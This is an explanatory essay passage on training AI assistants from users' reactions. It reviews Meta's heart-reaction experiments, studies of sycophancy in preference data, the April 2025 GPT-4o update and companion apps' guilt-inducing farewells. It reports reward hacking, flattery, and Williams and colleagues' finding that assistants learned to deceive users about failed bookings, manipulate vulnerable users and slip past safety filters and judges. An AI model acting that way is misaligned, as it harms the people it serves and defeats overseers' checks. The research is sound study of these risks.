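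The statistical tests are also too confident. They treat every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to each version and some people click hearts far more than others. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a correction for the simple case in which every user sends the same number of prompts, m. The variance grows by a factor of

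1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how similar one user's results are to each other, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). If each user sent ten prompts and ρ were 0.05, the factor would be 1.45. The p-value for the moderate version, which is the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance, would rise from 0.034 to about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. The aggressive version's 28% increase would easily remain significant.

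A more basic problem is that the researchers used hearts as a proxy for retention, which was itself a proxy for satisfaction. They chose hearts because people who clicked them tended to come back, but did not report whether more users came back to the versions trained on hearts.

Even if they had, returning to a chatbot does not show that it benefits the user. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used companion chatbots more intensively tended to keep doing so, and that this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. The study was observational, so other differences between the users may explain the result, but it is still a reason not to treat retention as a measure of benefit.

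Meta's test did not measure whether users were better off. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, recommends looking at later outcomes such as clarity, regret and progress towards goals. Meta could have asked a sample of users a week later whether the advice had worked.

### What the researchers proposed

Meta's researchers controlled the farewell hack mainly by trying several weights and favouring the moderate one. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, instead of simply mixing the rewards. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user was leaving, but not when they had just said hello.

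They also propose stronger reward models, cleaner data, other signals such as retention or trust, and better tools for understanding what training has changed. They note that such tools are needed more with user feedback, because users rather than researchers define what the reward means. Researchers can write down what they want from a helpful answer, but they have to infer why people clicked a heart.

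### Other attempts to learn from reactions

Another Meta team, Nie and colleagues, was more cautious in its work on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which used models built before Meta published the heart study. The team trained separate models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It decided that these predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards because an assistant could exploit their biases.

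People tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, and the heart study found the same bias. The team linked this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT after using thumbs as a reward. Users also seldom rewarded a clarifying question, waiting instead for the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over asking what the person meant. The model could also raise its accuracy by recognising the type of conversation, since romantic role-play and image requests attracted different proportions of positive and negative reactions.

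Nie and colleagues kept only the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, and used them to help choose example answers for training. Their main reward came from annotators' pairwise preferences, but this reward could fail too. One version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons judged by the preference reward model on users' prompts. When it went live, one measure of engagement did not improve and another fell by 2.9%. The team then advised keeping this win rate below 65%, although a later version that reached 68.1% was one of the project's most successful. The project aimed for engagement, so these results do not show which assistant was better for its users.

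Other researchers have used what users write as feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which Meta researchers co-wrote, trains models using users' written follow-ups and earlier conversations. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on the attitude expressed in a user's next message. Its labelling instructions include a separate category for neutral messages and allow a check of the answer's quality when the user's attitude is unclear. Moving on to the next question therefore does not automatically count against the answer, whereas a missing heart did at Meta.

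The closest successor to the heart experiment comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 25 kinds of user behaviour, some over several periods. The behaviours include appreciation, complaints, distress, new insights and returning within a week. This set is much closer to a reaction vector than a single heart is, although it mixes emotions with actions.

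The team first tested different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding agreement alone raised predicted retention 95% as much as rewarding a mixture of 26 predictions. But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress. The researchers interpreted this as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages had the opposite effect and encouraged users to dwell on their problems.

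The mixture did not prevent reward hacking either. With one training method, the word "later" made up 70% of everything the assistant wrote. A separate model for predicting retention still rated this assistant 7 percentage points above the baseline, close to the best result of 7.7. The researchers found the problem by reading the conversations.

Zhu and colleagues released a version trained with the 26-part mixture and compared it with the existing chatbot, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, while total time in conversation did not change significantly. Users also expressed more positive emotion, appreciation and insight, and their distress did not clearly change. This is better evidence than a rise in hearts alone, because several signs improved together and the team analysed one conversation per user. However,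 language models labelled the emotions and insights, and their labels agreed least on the therapeutic signs that the company most wanted to encourage. The team did not measure changes in depression symptoms, because too few users complete the questionnaires.

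## Do preference labels and thumbs make assistants sycophantic?

Using heart reactions as feedback made Meta's assistant more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye early, but emotional feedback could still be better than pairwise preferences and thumbs if those do more harm. The main criticism of preferences and thumbs is that they cause sycophancy. The argument is that people favour answers that agree with them, reward models learn to score those answers highly, and training then makes agreement more common.

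Any of these steps could fail. For example, people might favour agreement mostly when they are right, or they might value accuracy more than agreement, in which case training would make an assistant less sycophantic.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users hinted that they believed a wrong answer. When users wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

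All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so these tests could not show whether the feedback caused their sycophancy. The researchers therefore examined the labels, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the other features were equal.

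Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer won. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that agreed persuasively. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconception themselves and could not look anything up, so when they chose the false answer, it was probably because they believed it, not because it flattered them. Letting annotators check facts would help with such errors, but would do less for users who enjoy praise of their own work.

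### Agreeing with people who are right

An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so a preference for agreeable answers is not necessarily a preference for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They had a language model judge whether each user's claims were valid and score each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). They counted an answer as improper agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

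They applied this to three sets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. Community Alignment collected choices from annotators in five countries to study how values differ.

The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other one minus how often it was less agreeable. The last two rows give the same difference for improper agreement and for wrongly challenging a user.

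| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Improper agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Improper challenge | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

People favoured agreeable answers, but the user was often right in those cases, and in many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference for improper agreement was much smaller. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers agreed improperly, it won about 55% of the time.

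Voters more strongly disliked being wrongly contradicted. When only one answer in Chatbot Arena improperly challenged the user, that answer won about 26% of the time. This preference is sensible, but a reward model that cannot distinguish correct users from mistaken ones may learn to give lower scores to any challenge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly warn that rewarding agreement with valid claims can teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

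### What the raters were asked to do

The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task may explain this. One of their examples is a tenant who wants to punish a negligent landlord by posting bad reviews from several accounts. Someone voting on their own question in Chatbot Arena can pick the answer they like, and an angry tenant may like the one that supports the plan. An annotator in a project about values may think harder about whether the plan is right, and prefer an answer that suggests one honest review instead.

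The datasets also differ in their participants, topics and answers, any of which could contribute. In Community Alignment, 70% of comparisons were between equally agreeable answers, against 52% in Chatbot Arena, so fewer of its comparisons could produce a gap in either direction. Among Community Alignment's U.S. annotators alone, the more agreeable answer won by 10.1 points where the user had made a false factual claim. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers would have to give the same people the same answers with different instructions.

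The figures for particular kinds of claim are also rough. When the researchers repeated the grading with two other language models, any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, if either, only 54% to 61% of the time. The overall gap was still positive in every dataset with all three graders.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that labels favour agreement most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because a person who states a misconception probably believes it. Meta's comparison gives this mixed support. Chatbot Arena had by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims, but HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of a user, had the largest gap overall. If the conjecture is right, thumbs are riskier than comparisons by independent annotators, since thumbs nearly always come from the person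 who asked.

### Flattery earns trust

People who ask for personal advice have a stake in the answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, respond when people describe their own behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

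The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant, which was sycophantic in half of the conversations.

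After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant felt 25% more certain of being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where certainty was 43% to 62% higher and willingness to repair the relationship was 21% to 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

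Participants also rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. Those who had read the sycophantic assistant's replies or talked to it trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more. Participants often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Reaction vectors have this problem too. In the café example, trust was the only reaction that favoured the answer with the correction. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that many people would trust the flattering answer more, so rewarding trust could also encourage flattery.

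Neither a friendlier writing style nor attributing the replies to a human instead of an AI changed how much the replies affected people's judgments of the conflict. Removing the compliments and exclamation marks but keeping the endorsement would therefore probably not remove the harm.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply. The researchers had tried writing neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. Each participant also judged only one assistant, which is more like giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down than choosing between two answers. Someone who saw both replies might have noticed what the flattering one left out.

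Naveed and Fain, by contrast, found that people rated openly sycophantic versions of an assistant no higher than an uninstructed one. The two results may be compatible. The sycophantic assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, so an uninstructed assistant may already be agreeable enough to get most of the benefit.

Some users notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed posts and comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Users complained about praise at the start of every reply, and some tested the assistant by proposing business ideas they knew to be weak. Others, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation and found it helpful. The researchers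 searched for words related to sycophancy, so their sample is weak evidence of how many ordinary users notice it. Still, a user who recognises flattery may click thumbs down on an answer that another user likes.

### What reward models learn

A reward model trained on people's labels that slightly favour agreement might reproduce that preference, exaggerate it or miss it. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used in training Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments. It scored persuasive answers that agreed with a misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answers scored higher 45% of the time.

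In the first comparison, people had written the bare corrections, while another Anthropic reward model had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. So the 95% figure partly reflects a preference for detailed, well-written answers over short ones. The 45% figure is better evidence of a problem because both answers gave reasons.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model with a request for truthful answers inserted at the start of the conversation. Without any retraining, it consistently chose less sycophantic answers. The model had evidently learned something about the difference between truth and flattery, but normally gave it too little weight.

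*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and people had similar preferences on sycophancy, although the reward models exaggerated people's preferences for jargon and vague statements. Language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human labels with AI judgments, or with the simulated users that most emotional reward systems rely on, could therefore make sycophancy worse.

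Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a false claim. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models favoured the corrections on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% they gave the agreeing answers a higher average score, so training would reward the error on those prompts.

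### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira and colleagues also work out when training makes agreement more common. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

exp(score / β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As before, a smaller β means stronger training.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time, and people choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one in 55% of comparisons, about the rate for improper agreement in Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer then scores 0.2 points higher than the correcting one. If nothing else affects the scores, the trained assistant behaves as follows.

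| β | How often the assistant agrees with the false claim |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

A slight preference in the labels can thus decide most answers after strong training. If people instead chose the correction 55% of the time, training with a β of 0.1 would cut agreement from 20% to 3%.

Training also adds less agreement when the starting model is already confident of the right answer. If the model agreed with the claim only 0.1% of the time, the same bias in favour of agreement and a β of 0.1 would raise this to just 0.7%.

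Strong training can also reverse the effect of weak training. If every correction scores 0, 95% of agreeing answers score −1, and the other 5% are persuasive enough to score 3, agreement scores 0.8 points less than correction on average. Weak training, with a β of 5, reduces the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 18%. Stronger training increases it, to 25% with a β of 1 and 84% with a β of 0.5, because it gives much more weight to the few persuasive answers. A developer who checked only the average scores, or stopped testing after a short training run, would miss this increase.

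Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with best-of-N, a simpler form of optimisation in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

This helps explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues had found with Claude 2's reward model. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what the user wanted to hear.

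Sycophancy was already present when that training began, so earlier stages must have contributed. The researchers argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it, so the one used failed to correct the problem even where it did not cause it.

A model can win more approval without agreeing with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved of the answers more, but correctness barely changed.

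### Rewarding empathy

A sycophantic reward can also come from sources other than preference labels. Many developers have a language model grade answers using a rubric, a written list of criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics about kind or sociable behaviour encourage improper agreement.

They chose 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write two rubrics for each, one emphasising the value and one prioritising its opposite. The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

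The researchers then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed improperly 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained to suppress it and 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral rubric. The gap between emphasis and suppression grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 by the end, as one would expect if training amplifies the preference. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

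The effects were modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values that seemed likely to favour agreement. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage sycophancy, but not how often this happens in real products. The risk seems to depend on how a rubric defines a value. For example, a rubric could define empathy as recognising that a café owner will be disappointed, without pretending that the sales figures add up.

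### Sycophancy without new training

An assistant can become more sycophantic even when its training stays the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to tempt them into improper agreement, with and without a short profile of the user. Adding a profile that matched the user raised improper agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Every model became more sycophantic, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

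Without any profile, the models' rates of improper agreement ranged from about 0.2% to 48%. The lowest rates suggest that training on human feedback doesn't make sycophancy unavoidable. The test may favor Claude models, which had the lowest rates, because an earlier version of Claude wrote the messages. The invented users also had unusually clear opinions, so profiles probably have smaller effects in ordinary use.

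### Removing the reward for agreement

Developers could subtract a penalty from the score whenever an assistant agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the 55% example it is 0.2 points, which is how much higher agreement scored. Their method leaves the rest of the score unchanged, so the assistant can still learn to be clear or polite.

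They did not test this penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy. The penalty mainly requires software that can detect agreement with a false claim. A café owner who asks only for help with a loyalty card never states that the sales projection is right, so a detector could easily miss the problem. Training might also teach the assistant to agree in ways the detector doesn't recognise.

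Correcting one bias can have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that reduced reward models' bias toward long answers. The methods also made the models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. A penalty on agreement might similarly discourage an assistant from agreeing with users who are right.

Another approach is to make the reward easier to inspect. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds rewards from separate written criteria, so a developer can see how much sycophancy adds to a score and change its weight. The model can still learn each criterion's importance from people's choices, but a fixed rule prevents it from rewarding sycophancy.

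### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product began with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. As one of several intended improvements, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which describes what happened next. Engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a few of the best with some users. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

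OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to new models before release, in what it called "vibe checks". Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to continue conversations and praised users excessively. They set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's own account is milder. The company says that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

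OpenAI did not yet measure sycophancy before releasing a model, so no formal test could settle the matter. Its other evaluations looked good but a few testers were uneasy, and the company chose to rely on the evaluations.

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained about ChatGPT's absurd praise. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious examples, including reports that ChatGPT had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

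By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Did the thumbs cause it?

OpenAI's published "early assessment" was that changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data had each looked beneficial, but may together have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift, and said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

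The two answers to the café owner show how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives answer A, which points out the error, 1 point and answer B, which praises the plan, 0.5. The thumbs reward gives answer A −1 and answer B 1. If thumbs make up 10% of the total, answer A scores higher, 0.8 to 0.55. If they make up 30%, answer B scores higher, 0.65 to 0.4, even though each reward still gives the answers the same points.

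OpenAI did not say what its main reward signal was. If that signal came from annotators' pairwise preferences, the episode would be evidence in favour of those labels, because they would have limited the sycophancy that thumbs feedback encouraged.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, where staff who examined the training found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of thumbs by training two otherwise identical models, one with thumbs feedback and one without, and comparing their sycophancy.

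Some details point to other causes as well. An OpenAI model designer said that the update's original system prompt had unintended effects on its behaviour. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who criticised "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI says it introduced the thumbs reward in the April update, so the reward probably does not explain the earlier version's sycophancy.

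Outsiders could not check any of this. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes, without technical details or independent verification.

The episode gives much stronger evidence about testing. OpenAI's live tests measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. An assistant that had learned to get thumbs-ups through flattery would do well on a test that counted them. The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and live tests over the judgment of the staff who had talked to the model.

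The favourable test results and the later complaints may also reflect different amounts of exposure. A compliment can be pleasant at first but becomes irritating when every answer includes one. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour.

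OpenAI's longer account a few days later focused on how it approves new models. It said it would test for sycophancy before release and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if live tests looked good. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, improve its live tests, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. These changes make someone more likely to catch a sycophantic model, but they do not by themselves stop training from producing one. OpenAI did not say it would stop using thumbs as a reward.

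In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it validated users less and challenged delusional beliefs more, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. That October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

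## Can training on how users react teach an assistant to manipulate them?

Flattery appeals to users as they already are, but an assistant can also raise its score by changing them. A reaction depends on two things:

reaction = f(answer, state of the user)

Training on users' reactions rewards an assistant for a warmer reaction, whether better advice or manipulation produced it. Suppose an assistant spends several messages making a café owner anxious about rival cafés, then calls the owner's business plan brilliant. The praise brings relief as well as pleasure, so the owner may react more warmly than if the assistant had praised the plan at once, even though neither the plan nor the advice is any better.

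An assistant can learn to manipulate users without intending to, because training reinforces any answers that happen to put users in a more generous mood. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) attribute the incentive to manipulate to imperfect feedback rather than to any particular training method. They expect more powerful methods to make manipulation more effective.

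Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, so an assistant trained on their reactions can learn which tricks work on a particular kind of person. Paid annotators have moods and blind spots too, but an assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### How easily can one message change a feeling?

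Some companion apps respond to a user's farewell with guilt or a teasing hint, and De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments on the effects of these replies. In one, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Participants who received a neutral goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. Those who received "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds.

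A second experiment, with 1,160 people, repeated the comparison after chats of 5 or 15 minutes. At both lengths, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale. It did not change how much people expected to enjoy continuing.

A single sentence can therefore change an emotion within seconds, without offering any facts. This is the main argument for thinking that emotions are easier to manipulate than considered judgments. An assistant can calm a nervous café owner just by sounding sure, but to mislead an annotator who checks the café's sums, it would have to give a false calculation that the annotator doesn't catch.

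Considered judgments can shift too, however. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic conversations left people more certain that they had been right.

Some emotional reactions can also discourage manipulation. In one reply in the farewell experiment, the companion grabbed the user by the arm. Among people who kept talking after it, 33% reacted negatively, compared with 4% after the hint. Counting messages would treat their complaints as engagement, while training on a reaction vector that includes anger could penalise the reply they were complaining about.

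The same vector would probably not detect the hint. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies. They rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but were no more inclined to stop using the app. Asking people directly about manipulation revealed a problem that their enjoyment and their plans to leave did not. This favours considered judgments, although the experiments did not train an assistant on either kind of feedback.

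De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from something else. A reward for time spent would favour such tactics, just as a reward for hearts led Meta's assistant to say goodbye too early. Among the apps included in the 37% average, the share of replies using these tactics ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The wellness app Flourish, which the average excludes, never used them. Chai's developers have published research on training chatbots for engagement, so its relatively low rate is a reason not to assume that such training explains the tactics.

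### Learning to mislead simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on feedback is enough to produce manipulation. They used four settings where they expected problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate roughly 128,000 opening situations. A small Llama model simulated the users and rated the assistant's messages. In the advice setting, GPT-4o-mini did the rating instead because Llama's ratings were not realistic enough.

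The assistant was another copy of the small Llama model, which had already gone through safety training. In each round it talked to the simulated users, and the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down. They trained the assistant on these labels with KTO, then repeated the process with the new version.

| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned to do |
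|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
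| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, although they went against the assistant's safety training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

The advice setting comes closest to a case where the assistant changes the user to get better ratings. The simulated user acts on the advice, enjoys the result, and then rates the assistant's next message more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, since few people enjoy a first cigarette that much.

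The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, except in exploratory runs with up to ten, where training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about slow manipulation, such as making someone dependent over weeks.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is implausible in therapy conversations, where many people would value a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues split the users in that setting into two groups. Background details implied that one group was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only this group rewarded encouragement of harmful urges. The other users came across as independent and gave sensible feedback.

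The assistant learned to encourage harmful urges in vulnerable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice, even when the vulnerable group made up only 2% of users. This result depended on cues that distinguished the two groups, though the assistant did not have to be told outright that the vulnerable users were gullible. Real users may give less consistent cues.

An assistant can score higher by flattering only the users who reward flattery. Suppose, using invented scores, that most users give candour 0.8 and flattery 0.3, while a vulnerable 2% give candour 0.3 and flattery 0.9.

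| What the assistant does | Score from the 98% | Score from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour for all | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Flattery for all | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.312 |
| Flattery for the 2% alone | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

An assistant does best by being candid with everyone unless it can tell users apart, in which case it does best by flattering those whom flattery is most likely to harm.

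The average doesn't show this because it rises from 0.790 to 0.802. A developer comparing the two versions would see a slight improvement and release the second. Reading random conversations may not reveal the problem either, since a sample of 100 contains two vulnerable users on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. These users' conversations also have the highest ratings, so a developer who investigated only low scores would never read them.

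Training can teach an assistant to manipulate vulnerable users even when they are a small minority. In idealised RLHF, training changes the assistant's answers to each kind of user according to that group's own scores. Suppose the assistant starts by flattering everyone 1% of the time, and β is 0.1. If it can recognise the vulnerable users, it ends up flattering them 80% of the time and everyone else less than 0.01% of the time. These percentages don't depend on how many users are vulnerable, although a smaller group gives training fewer examples to learn from.

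The assistant can learn to flatter users without being certain that they are vulnerable. Flattering a vulnerable user gains 0.6 and flattering anyone else loses 0.5, so flattery scores higher on average once the chance that a user is vulnerable exceeds 0.5/1.1, or about 45%. Suppose 80% of vulnerable users and 1% of the others use a certain phrase. Then 62% of the people who use it are vulnerable, and the assistant learns to flatter them all, including the 38% who would rather have candour. If 5% of the others used the phrase, only 25% of the people using it would be vulnerable, and candour would score higher.

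### Why safety data and filtering partly failed

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. In therapy conversations, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. In terms of the small model, such examples teach the assistant how to treat people in general, but it already treated most people well.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

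In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this as harmful. Users would eventually discover that a booking did not exist, but they might never suspect that the remark about the weather was manipulative.

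In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge recognised and removed most of the harmful answers, but the assistant still learned to give harmful answers from the borderline conversations that remained. Even with the worst examples removed, an assistant may therefore become more harmful than the examples it was trained on.

Standard tests did not reliably detect the manipulation. Training often did not change sycophancy or toxicity scores, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved some models' scores without making them safer in therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues compare the learned behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains the right cue, so a test without such cues would not trigger it.

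The assistant's written reasoning was no more reliable. The researchers asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users to reason in private before answering. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, although its training had included no written reasoning. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who relied on it would mostly see claims of good intentions.

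### Would emotional signals make this better or worse?

The feedback in these experiments was simulated and binary, so applying the results to emotional signals is an inference. The incentive to manipulate users would probably remain, because a user who gives a thumbs up for encouragement to take drugs would presumably also send a heart or sound delighted. An assistant that could hear the user's voice or see their face would also have more cues about who is vulnerable.

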